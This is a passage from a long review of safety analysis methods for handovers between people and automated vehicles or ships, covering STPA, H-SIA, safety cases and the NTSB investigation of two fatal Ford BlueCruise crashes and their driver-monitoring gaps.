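According to VALU3S, HISA has low technical maturity, no dedicated software tools and no application to real use cases. A follow-up, *Human Interaction Safety Analysis Method for Agreements with Connected Automated Vehicles* (2021), widens the method from handovers to every agreement between people and an automated vehicle, but again shows only a small example. HISA's second step is mostly listing sequences of events, which a computer can do much more thoroughly than a person. It would make sense to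 combine HISA with the kind of exhaustive search that Rushby used to find mode confusion, as long as the model included timing.

### Giving the machine a state of mind

The fault trees identify which errors can happen, but an analyst assessing risk still has to estimate how often they happen. Human reliability analysis estimates this using **performance-shaping factors**, which are conditions, such as time pressure, that methods like SPAR-H represent as multipliers.

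In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) consider what each of the nuclear factors would mean for a driver and a Level 3 car that work as a team. They take most of the factors from IDAC ("Information, Decision and Action in Crew context"), a model of how members of a control-room crew work together, and treat the car as one member of the crew.

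| Factor | In the driver | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How the driver divides attention between the task and other things | How the designers divide computing power among sensing, planning and control |
| Physical and mental condition | Alertness, fatigue, impairment | Badly calibrated sensors; shortage of memory, energy or processing power |
| Knowledge and experience | Past driving, with and without automation | "System maturity": the conditions in its data, its test results and the extent of its domain |
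| Bias | Noticing what fits one's expectations | Poor training data, simple algorithms, sensors that work badly in some conditions |
| Risk tolerance | Attitude to risk, which affects how much time the driver needs | Safety margins in the software |
| Stress | Varies with the driver's attitude and the level of automation | None |

Other factors describe the situation, such as "time load", which is the time available for an action divided by the time it takes. A driver who has 10 seconds for a takeover that takes 5 has a time load of 2. If the time load is below 1, the takeover comes too late. The same ratio applies to a car that has to recognise an obstacle and plan a route round it before reaching it.

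The most novel factors are those that belong to the team. "Role awareness" covers how well each member understands its own duties. For example, an alert driver may expect a properly working car to stop for roadworks, while its designers expect the driver to take over. An analyst who scored the driver and the car separately would find nothing wrong with either. Another factor, "direct supervision", concerns who is in charge, which in a control room is the shift supervisor. In a car, the driver should be able to overrule the machine, but a car that detects a drunk driver may have good reason not to obey. Correa-Jullian and colleagues leave open who should be in charge in that case.

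Some of the new factors might cover the effect of long fault-free operation, which SPAR-H leaves out. "Perceived familiarity" covers how recent events influence decisions, and "team cohesion" includes the driver's trust in the car. An analyst could use these to represent a driver who has relaxed after a year without trouble. But the paper gives no multipliers for them, so the analyst still doesn't know whether that driver is twice or 20 times as likely to miss a failure.

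The comparison between driver and car is useful as a checklist because it makes the analyst look for weaknesses in the software as carefully as in the person, but it is less useful for calculation. A tired driver gradually gets worse at almost everything, while a car that runs short of memory may work normally until it suddenly fails, so findings about fatigue in reactor operators don't apply to it. Correa-Jullian and colleagues concede that the factors designers fix in advance, such as the car's attention, skill and risk tolerance, may be hard to quantify. They think the driver and team factors will be easier because researchers have already done many experiments on drivers.

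The factors also overlap. A driver with a film playing on a phone has divided attention and an extra task, and probably trusts the car a good deal. An analyst who doubled the error probability for each of these three factors would multiply it by eight for what may be a single problem. Correa-Jullian and colleagues start from a hierarchy that lets analysts merge factors when they lack the data to separate them, and for now most analysts would have to merge many of them.

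Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, extend the list to remote operators of driverless fleets. They add factors that a company controls, such as the number of vehicles per operator, and note that three different companies may build the vehicle, write the software and run the control room. A software update from one company can change the job of another company's operators, whose procedures and training may then no longer match what the cars do. The paper says that "validation remains a challenge", because few projects have collected data on remote supervision.

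### Where the numbers come from

Much of this work does not yet include probabilities. For the lorries, Cosmin-Spanoche and colleagues say that analysts could add them to the diagrams once they have data from simulations and real roads. Researchers working on autonomous ships have started to build quantified versions, often by connecting the fault trees to Bayesian networks, which are models that calculate how the probability of one event changes with others. Some have also added the operator's workload to the trees, so that several errors become more likely at once when the tasks together demand more than the operator can manage. This is more realistic than treating the errors as independent.

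Such calculations can rank the causes of a collision and show which assumptions matter most, but they depend on the probabilities the analyst puts in. There are very few crewless cargo ships with records from which to estimate these, so analysts have to rely heavily on expert judgement, simulations and data from ordinary ships. A result such as "3 collisions per 10,000 voyages" would mostly reflect those inputs, even though it looks like a measurement.

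Experiments with drivers may help with some of them. *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, a UCLA doctoral dissertation, builds a causal model of a driver and a car as a team and compares it with how people behaved in a driving simulator. It studies selected performance-shaping factors in handovers from a Level 3 car, using measured performance and participants' own ratings. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes a related study of how warnings and the complexity of the surroundings affect drivers' workload and safety during takeovers. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, by Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, uses simulator takeovers to examine trust, attention and task load.

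This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing these models, and a real improvement on expert opinion. It tests whether certain factors change how people behave in a takeover, but it can't show that the fault trees include the failures that will matter on the road. Its numbers also have the usual limits of simulator studies.

### Is it worth the effort?

A joint analysis is better than separate studies of the machine and the person at finding faults that defeat both defences at once, such as the tracking error, and tasks that depend on information nobody provides.

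The Uber car in Tempe had a problem of the second kind. It suppressed braking, partly to let the operator take over, but did not alert her while doing so. In a concurrent task analysis, her task of taking over would need an interface task in which the car alerted her to the emergency, and the car had no such task. An analyst could have noticed this gap without data on operators or an estimate of how often pedestrians cross away from a crosswalk. The gap is easier to see in hindsight, and the analysis would have had to include the suppression. But Uber had built in the suppression deliberately, so its engineers knew about it.

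The method would have been less help with the San Francisco power cut. A diagram of one car and one adviser includes the task "answer the car's question", which usually goes well. To find the queue of questions, the analyst would have to include the rest of the fleet. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) covers fleets together with their operations centre, so the scope can be wider, but the analyst first has to think of a disturbance that affects many cars at once.

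Slow changes in people are also hard to represent. An event sequence covers a single encounter, but the operator's readiness depends on the months before it. If better software reduces how often the ship needs help, the analyst will lower the probability of event B failing. But the diagram does not require the analyst to raise the probability of failure at event D, even if the operator now gets only one alert a year.

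A thorough analysis takes a lot of work. The lorry study covers only the transitions between human and machine control, with one type of operation and without the optional second person in the cab. It still needed four event sequence diagrams, six main tasks for the driver and seven for the machine, with some tasks divided through five levels. The work also requires people who understand the software, the hardware and the operators, and they rarely work in the same department. The generic fault trees save some of this effort because analysts can adapt them instead of starting from scratch. But analysts may fill in the standard tree and stop looking for unusual features of their own design that it does not include, such as the second in which Uber's system gave no warning.

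It is also unclear how much the result depends on who does the analysis. Two teams could divide the same ferry operation into different tasks and find different failures. No one appears to have published an experiment in which several teams independently analysed the same system, or one that compared H-SIA's list of failures with the incidents that followed.

Researchers could test concurrent task analysis fairly cheaply. They could give several teams the design documents of a system that has since been in service for a few years, without its incident record, and count how many of the real incidents each team's fault trees contained. Other teams could use the same documents to analyse the machine and the operator separately. If the joint analyses found substantially more of the incidents, companies would have a good reason to pay for them. Until someone tries this, a company can reasonably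 use the method to find missing alerts and shared faults in a design, but should be wary of any accident rate it produces.

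## What do control-structure analysis and safety cases add?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. It is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because a person or a computer gives a dangerous command or fails to give a necessary one. STPA does not produce an accident rate, but its results can be used as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

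### STPA in four steps

Monkhouse applied a version of STPA to a Level 3 motorway feature, the automated lane-keeping system that a United Nations regulation covers.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system, such as following the car in front too closely. A car may do this for an hour without crashing, but it will crash if the car in front brakes hard.

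In the second step, the analyst draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who controls what. Command arrows run from each controller to what it controls, and feedback arrows run back. Here the driver can cancel the automation, the automation steers and brakes, and a monitoring system reports whether the driver seems attentive. The automation can also send the driver a takeover request. Monkhouse treats this as a command, which makes sense because it is meant to make the driver act.

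In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be dangerous: not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Each dangerous case is an **unsafe control action**. In the fourth step, the analyst works out scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action and writes requirements to prevent them.

This table simplifies Monkhouse's analysis of the takeover request.

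| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed: the lane ahead is closed and the car drives on | The map lacks a temporary closure | Update the map often and reject old data |
| Given when harmful: the driver does not respond, so the car stops in a live lane | The driver sees the message but does not know they must acknowledge it | State the driver's next action in the message |
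| Given too late: the car leaves its operational design domain before the driver is ready | Merging traffic and poor light make the situation hard to grasp | Allow more time in these conditions |
| Given too early:* the driver acknowledges the request and goes back to a phone | The designers treated an acknowledgement as readiness | Repeat the request nearer the limit |
| Withdrawn too soon: the request ends before the driver can recognise it | The monitoring system wrongly reports that the driver is ready | Keep driving until the driver is available and has acknowledged the request |

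\* An added example.

The second row fits its category awkwardly because the harm comes from the missing response and the stop that follows. A request in the middle of an emergency swerve would be a clearer example. The awkward fit matters little in practice, since the categories are meant to help the analyst think of cases.

The requirements leave harder questions open. Monkhouse writes that the car must keep control for "x s" after the request. STPA can establish that the design needs a time limit, but the analyst has to get the number from experiments on takeover times. Two of the requirements can also conflict. If the driver never becomes ready, the car cannot both keep driving until the driver is ready and stay within its domain. It has to stop, perhaps in a live lane, which is what made the case in the second row dangerous.

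### Adding the driver's beliefs

A simple control structure shows the human as a box that receives feedback and sends commands, but not how the person chooses those commands. Megan France's extension to STPA adds some of this detail. As Monkhouse describes it, the analyst considers how the person selects an action, what they believe, and how they update those beliefs.

Suppose a driver acknowledges a takeover request but then does not steer. The analyst might consider four explanations:

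- The driver is wrong about the *state* of the system and thinks the car is still driving.
- The driver is wrong about its *behaviour* and thinks it will keep steering for a few seconds after the acknowledgement.
- The driver is wrong about the *surroundings* and thinks the road ahead is straight.
- The driver's beliefs were right a moment ago, but sunlight on the display hid the change of mode.

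A clearer signal might correct the first belief, but it would not help a driver who misunderstands what the car does after an acknowledgement. This method can include beliefs that are hard to reduce to a few states, such as a driver's confidence that the car will avoid a bag in the road. But it does not search every sequence of events, unlike a state-machine check for mode confusion.

### Applications to remote operation

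*Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025) uses STPA to study a ship that an operator supervises from a control centre. The control structure runs from the operator through an interface to the ship's automation, and then to its navigation system. The paper lists four losses (life, property, the mission and the operator's reputation) and 12 hazards.

Many of the unsafe control actions come from the interface between the operator and the automation. The operator may send a command at the wrong time because data arrived late, or the interface may pass on a command that is already out of date. The interface may also prevent the operator from overriding the automation, so the ship hits an object the operator has seen.

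Hasbullah and Theotokatos recommend backup systems, timely feedback and automatic checks for corrupted data. They also recommend that the interface require confirmation before critical actions and accept only commands within a safe range. These last two measures could make an override harder in an emergency, when the operator might need a turn sharper than the permitted range or lose time confirming it. An analyst should therefore apply STPA to each countermeasure as well, because each one changes the control structure.

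The study relies on secondary data, which its authors acknowledge may limit its accuracy and practical relevance. It identifies plausible faults for designers to check, but does not establish how often they occur in a working control centre.

Hasbullah and Theotokatos cite a 2021 STPA of remotely driven road vehicles by Hoffmann and Diermeyer, which identified ways that feedback from the vehicle can lead its operator into error. For instance, a frozen video picture could make a road look clear after a pedestrian has stepped into it. The operator's decision would be reasonable given that picture, so telling the operator to be more careful would do little good.

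### Who is responsible for each part of driving?

Monkhouse's model divides driving into three levels, and the human and the machine can both contribute at any of them. The levels are strategy, such as choosing a route; manoeuvring, such as keeping to a lane or avoiding an obstacle; and the basic control of steering, acceleration and braking. Analysts often put the driver at the top of the control structure, as if the driver gave orders and the car carried them out, and Monkhouse argues that this hides how control is shared.

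The analyst lists the abilities that safe driving requires and decides who performs each one, who monitors it and who keeps it safe. The analyst then concentrates on commands that both the human and the machine can influence.

One of her case studies is a Level 2 motorway feature that keeps the car in the middle of its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. The driver is mostly responsible for avoiding obstacles, and both the driver and the feature control the steering. When the driver steers round a fallen load, the feature may steer the car back towards it.

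In a more subtle scenario, the driver sees an object far ahead, feels the steering wheel move, and assumes the car has detected the object and is avoiding it, when the car is only adjusting its position in the lane. In another, the driver nudges the wheel by accident, and the car treats this as the driver taking over and switches the feature off. Monkhouse suggests specifying how hard and for how long the driver must steer to cancel the feature, and making it obvious whether the car is steering.

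Monkhouse tried to compare her results with an earlier STPA of lane centring by Becker and colleagues. Their control structure has more than 20 commands, so considering four kinds of error for each gives over 80 cases to examine. Hers has nine commands, only two of which involve shared control. Those two commands give eight basic cases, although she examines each case separately for each driving ability that affects the command.

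The smaller diagram is easier to work with but leaves out some detail. Monkhouse acknowledges that it cannot explicitly show how the steering and braking systems coordinate to turn the car. But she found that the car might follow old, erased lane markings through roadworks, which she did not find in the earlier analysis. She could not tell whether her method or her experience led her to notice this.

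The comparison did not settle which method works better. Becker and colleagues considered only faults in the electronics, while Monkhouse also considered mistaken beliefs and software that works as designed but misjudges the road. She calls her evaluation of the method "somewhat inconclusive".

Monkhouse also held a workshop with engineers at Oxbotica, a company developing automated vehicles. They liked the three levels, but when they separately recorded who was responsible for each part of driving, their answers differed. She could not tell whether the method was unreliable or the engineers knew different things about their system. Either way, the exercise seems worthwhile, because engineers should discover any disagreement about who must avoid an obstacle before someone drives the vehicle.

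### Comparing two decision loops

A similar analysis can begin before there is a working system to test. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the human and the machine as two loops. Each observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts, and the two exchange information. The loops may run at very different speeds.

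The analyst first draws the activities of the human and the machine and marks every point where they interact. At each point, the analyst applies a general list of possible failures, adapted to the system, then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues use two lists, or "lenses". One covers how people might use the machine's output: as intended, incorrectly, for a harmful purpose, or not at all. The other covers the output itself, including its accuracy, its bias, whether a small change in the input changes the answer greatly, how the machine reports uncertainty, and how it performs near the edge of its domain.

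They intend the method for any team made up of a person and an autonomous system. They illustrate it with a command-and-control example, a fictional AI assistant for air traffic controllers. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the assistant recommends where to fit it into the landing sequence, and the controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to bring in an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency.

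One possible failure is that the recommended sequence keeps changing. If, to use invented figures, the assistant revised it every 10 seconds and the controller needed 20 seconds to check it, the controller could never finish checking one sequence before the next appeared. Another possible failure is that the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time. According to Larwood and colleagues, the controller may then start to ignore the assistant, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them.

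Designers could steady the sequence by having the assistant change its recommendation only when the new one is clearly better. This would give the controller time to check each recommendation but might delay an urgent change. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring controllers for unusual patterns of acceptance, such as accepting every recommendation within a second, which probably means the controller is not checking them.

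The method is similar to concurrent task analysis, which also matches the human's tasks with the machine's. The new method's main advantage is a more detailed list of ways that AI output can mislead someone. The paper works through only part of one invented example, so it does not show whether designers who use the method find more faults.

### Turning the analysis into an argument

To establish that the finished system is safe, a developer with a list of faults still needs to show that the list is good enough, that the design deals with each fault, and that the remedies work.

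Monkhouse sets out a safety case for this purpose. Its main claim is that the car avoids accidents caused by shared control. Three further claims support it:

1. The analysis has found all the unsafe control actions and the scenarios that could cause them.
2. The safety requirements deal with all of them.
3. Tests, including tests of those scenarios, show that the car and driver share control safely.

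The word "all" in the first claim is hard to justify. A completed table shows that the analyst considered every category, but the analyst could still have missed cases. Monkhouse did not do the testing herself, so her example shows how to build the argument but does not complete it.

An argument about takeovers might include the claim: "After a takeover request, the car keeps control until the driver is ready or it has stopped safely." This is what a developer would need to support it:

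| What must be true | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows how the car could give up control too soon | An STPA that people outside the design team have reviewed | Nobody thought of an important case |
| The software waits for the monitoring system to report that the driver is ready | Tests with delayed signals and broken sensors | A combination of faults that the tests left out |
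| Drivers whom the system reports as ready can drive safely | Takeovers in traffic by ordinary owners, including tired and distracted ones | A driver may look ready without understanding the traffic |
| The car can stop safely if the driver never becomes ready | Track tests and a survey of stopping places on the route | There may be no free hard shoulder |

The third assumption is the most likely to fail. A camera can detect where a driver is looking, but the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle were looking at it. The car could follow its rules and still hand control to somebody who did not know how fast the traffic behind was approaching. Good evidence about the software cannot make up for weak evidence about whether the driver is ready. To claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 "ready" drivers take over badly, the developer would need about 3,000 takeovers without a failure.

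A safety case makes this gap easier to find because it shows which evidence supports which claim. Without one, a developer might present many software tests and leave the reader to assume that they also cover the driver.

### When a safety case is too reassuring

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they may look for evidence that supports a decision they have already made. The safety case for the British *Nimrod* aircraft is an example. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed important dangers, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe.

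The 2023 IWASS meeting, which had 39 participants, was about safety cases. Correa-Jullian and colleagues, who edited its proceedings, report that no clear guidelines exist on what evidence to include or which methods suit a particular system. A developer may therefore have to present the results and also argue that each method is appropriate and that together the methods cover enough. The participants suggested involving independent experts on the methods, who might notice when a team has relied on a familiar method that does not suit the system.

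The participants also discussed the limits of evidence about people, since even a trained safety driver is a "grey box" who may act unpredictably and be unable to explain a decision afterwards. Software that learns from data can be similarly hard to explain. They suggested limiting a system to conditions in which its developers have shown it to be safe, but recognised that developers also need evidence about what happens when it leaves those conditions.

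In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects from a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, in fields from driving to healthcare. Only one, on AI for an ambulance service, used a method to study the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, equipment, surroundings and organisation around the technology.

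One of the driving projects developed a neural network to predict how a driver would respond to a takeover, including how long it would take. The project described its approach as human-centred and involved users in its evaluation. Preston and colleagues object that the project was still mainly about the algorithm. They argue that a study of how a person interacts with one machine must also cover the conditions in which the person will use it.

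This is a fair criticism of many safety cases, although the wider system matters more in some operations than in others. In a control room, staffing and shift length can determine whether anyone has time to answer an alert. For a private car, the analyst might need to include the salesperson who explains the feature, or a relative who borrows the car without reading the manual. No safety case can cover every influence, so developers need a way to decide which to include. Preston and colleagues plan a framework for this but have not built it yet.

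### STPA or H-SIA?

H-SIA, which includes concurrent task analysis, starts with a sequence of events and traces failures through the human's and the machine's tasks, while STPA starts with the commands they can give. The two methods can find many of the same faults, but each makes some easier to see.

| | STPA | H-SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Commands and feedback | Events in a particular encounter |
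| Especially useful for | Missing or conflicting commands | Faults that spread or defeat several defences |
| Probabilities | Does not calculate them | Can calculate them if the analyst has suitable data |
| Main source of work | Each command, its unsafe forms and their causes | Each event, its tasks and its fault tree |

STPA, like H-SIA, could have exposed the missing alert in Uber's test car, because the analyst has to consider what happens if the car does not issue a takeover request when one is needed.

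STPA seems better suited than H-SIA to the confusion on the *McCain*. The diagram would show two consoles that could control the same rudder, and the analyst would have to consider what happens when a sailor at one takes control without the agreement of the sailor at the other. H-SIA is more useful when a tracking error misleads both a ship and its operator. An STPA analyst could list that error as a cause of two unsafe commands, but would not calculate how much it raises the chance of a collision.

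An STPA analyst would have to include the whole fleet in the control-structure diagram, as in H-SIA, to identify the queue of cars that formed during the San Francisco power cut.

STPA does not require probabilities, which is an advantage for a new system with no accident record. It can still be slow, because each unsafe command can have many causes and the analyst has to repeat the work when the design changes. It also gives a company little help in deciding which of 50 scenarios to fix first. H-SIA can help with that, but building its fault trees takes more work, and inaccurate probabilities can put the scenarios in the wrong order.

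Direct comparisons between methods are difficult. Monkhouse notes that analysing the same large project twice can be prohibitively expensive, and that differences between the analysts can affect the result. In a smaller comparison, published in 2019, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and a traditional method, failure mode and effects analysis, to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. This is a reason not to assume that a newer method must find more, but it provides little evidence about handovers.

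The test suggested for concurrent task analysis could also compare H-SIA with STPA, if some of the teams used STPA and every team recorded its hours. Researchers should count distinct faults rather than entries, because one team might list a single fault as ten entries.

There is also no agreed rule for deciding when an older method is inadequate. Correa-Jullian and colleagues list this among the open questions in the 2023 proceedings. A reasonable test would be whether the method can represent how the system might fail. A conventional fault tree may be enough for a brake valve that either opens or sticks. But if a correct command can become dangerous because the driver thinks the car is still steering, the analyst needs a method that includes the driver's belief.

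It would make sense for a team working on a new takeover design to start with STPA, while the design is still easy to change. The team could then use H-SIA for the few scenarios where one fault might cause both the driver and the car to fail, and quantify those scenarios only where it had data. If the two analyses gave different answers about who was in control at any point in the handover, the team should resolve the difference before writing the safety case.

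## How are driver readiness and handovers tested, monitored and regulated?

A safety case for a takeover needs evidence that the driver is ready. A car cannot measure readiness directly, so its designers treat the position of the driver's hands and eyes as a sign of attention. In two fatal crashes in 2024, the monitoring system rated both drivers as attentive until impact.

### How a car monitors its driver

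Older systems detect a driver's hands with a sensor that measures turning force on the steering wheel. The sensor may not detect a light grip, and a weight hung on the rim may register as a hand. When a Tesla crashed in Williston, Florida, in 2016, its Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds.

Newer systems point a camera at the driver. Software estimates head position and eye direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen or the centre screen. Ford's BlueCruise monitors drivers this way. It steers and controls speed on mapped motorways without the driver's hands on the wheel, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout.

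NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the alerts worked in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes:

1. After the driver has looked away for 5 seconds without a break, a message appears on the instrument display. A chime sounds too, unless the driver is looking at that display.
2. A driver who keeps looking at the display gets the chime 3 seconds later.
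3. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
4. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 miles per hour, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the 5-second timer. A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for an hour without an alert. That driver would be looking away 96 percent of the time and, at 75 miles per hour, would travel about 160 metres between glances.

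Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert when they add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
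| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Even a system that met all of these conditions could not detect whether the driver was thinking about the road. Cameras can also monitor for drowsiness, but Ford's was not designed to detect drowsiness or alcohol. The car had a separate feature that inferred drowsiness from unsteady steering, but it was no use when BlueCruise was on because the driver was not steering.

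### San Antonio: many short looks at a screen

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was travelling in BlueCruise's hands-free mode at 74.7 miles per hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. He received two alerts with a chime, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. The monitoring system recorded his gaze for the last 5 seconds.

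| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda at the start | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 167 m | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 120 m | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 107 m | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 m | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 m | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 7 m | Road |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second out of 5. Each glance reset the timer, so the system gave no alert and classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

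By then it was nearly too late to stop. If he had recognised the danger at the first of those glances, started braking 1.5 seconds later and slowed at 7 metres per second squared, he would still have hit the Honda at about 26 miles per hour, though he might have steered round it. The alert 8 seconds before impact came when the Honda was about 270 metres away, which was early enough to stop. He must have looked up soon afterwards, because the alert did not progress to the next stage. But looking up for a fifth of a second was enough to clear it, and a driver needs longer than that to recognise at night that a car ahead is stationary.

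The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems slightly too high, because most of the inattention that triggered the first alert came before those 30 seconds. The records show that he looked away for at least 10 seconds, which would still have reached Euro NCAP's limit for repeated glances unless he had looked at the road for 2 seconds in between.

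Police found no signs that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level around four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. This may explain why he had stopped there, but investigators could not establish the reason.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, probably on a phone

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 miles per hour through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra. Both men died, one standing beside the cars and the other getting out of his car. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the crash.

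The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for all of the last 5 seconds, and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it took 2 seconds before the impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and told him to look at a phone. Every time he did, the system recorded that he was looking at the road. The camera sat on the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not capture anything between the wheel and the windscreen.

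Investigators estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, roughly twice the legal standard of 0.08. A blood test also found the active compound in cannabis, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken, so the drug's effect is uncertain. When the NTSB held its hearing in March 2026, she faced a pending charge of homicide while driving under the influence, according to the Associated Press.

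Both cars had automatic emergency braking switched on. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, while braking requires 5. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary car at night and at motorway speed.

Adaptive cruise control did not help either, because Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 miles per hour if the sensors had never detected them moving. Signs and bridges can look like stopped cars, and braking suddenly for them is dangerous. The design is defensible if the driver is watching the road. However, the owner's manual did not mention it, so even a careful reader would not have known that stopping for a stationary car at 75 miles per hour was entirely up to the driver.

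### Overreliance without a defect

NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the system's inability to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's combination of features, which let drivers use BlueCruise without the function that keeps the car near the speed limit. That function could also be set to allow 20 miles per hour over the limit.

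Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. A Ford spokesperson also called alcohol impairment a key factor, according to ArcaMax. The absence of defects is compatible with the NTSB's findings. The timer reset after 0.2 seconds because Ford had designed it to, and the driver could fail to notice the Honda without any equipment failing. The point about alcohol applies to the Ford's driver only in the Philadelphia crash.

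The San Antonio crash is better evidence about automation, because the driver was sober, experienced with the system and using an ordinary navigation screen. In the other crash, a drunk driver with a phone was going 27 miles per hour over the limit and might well have crashed without BlueCruise. Investigators could not interview either driver, so they inferred overreliance from the pattern of glances and alerts.

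The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them. It asked Ford to count repeated short glances, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require similar monitoring in every new car with Level 2 automation. NHTSA is conducting its own investigation of BlueCruise, which it upgraded in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

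### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

At the hearing, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called hands-free systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". The main support for this is a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. She compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After she controlled for factors such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. In an earlier study, by contrast, she found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many crashes into the vehicle in front as cars without them.

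The 2024 study compares cars that have the feature with cars that do not, whether or not the driver had switched it on, so a moderate effect is hard to detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that owners use the feature mainly on motorways, where a tenth of their crashes happen, and that it prevents 30 percent of those. Their total falls by 3 percent, which other differences between the cars could easily hide. If the feature instead caused 30 percent more crashes on motorways, the total would rise by the same small amount. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that partial automation makes a large difference to an owner's overall risk, but it provides little evidence about the risk per mile while the system is on. The Nissan and BMW systems also date from before 2020, so a newer hands-free system might do better or worse.

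Tesla publishes separate crash rates for miles driven with and without Autopilot, and they show far fewer crashes per mile with it on. However, drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted an earlier set of these figures. The apparent reduction of 43 percent shrank to about 10 percent once he allowed for the type of road, and became an increase of about 11 percent once he also allowed for drivers' ages. He had to estimate both adjustments from other data, so the 11 percent increase is weak evidence that Autopilot is dangerous, but it is better evidence that the original comparison could not show that Autopilot was safe.

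Naturalistic studies, in which researchers record people during ordinary driving, give a clearer picture of attention. Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT examined 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched from Autopilot to manual control, and found that the drivers looked at the road less before the switch than after it. The study compared each driver with themselves, so differences between Tesla owners and other people cannot explain the result. The timing may still explain some of it, because people who are about to take over, or have just done so, have a reason to look ahead.

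Such a study measures where people look but not how often they crash. Looking at a phone for three seconds is probably less dangerous while the car is steering well than while nobody is steering. Glance data alone cannot show whether that protection outweighs the risk of the extra time spent looking away.

### Does stricter monitoring change behaviour?

People respond to alerts. In an IIHS study led by Alexandra Mueller, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month. They got a reminder to put their hands on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, and usually responded within a few seconds. As the weeks passed, they let fewer reminders escalate, but they also spent more time doing other things and looking away from the road. They had apparently learned to satisfy the system by nudging the wheel at the right moment.

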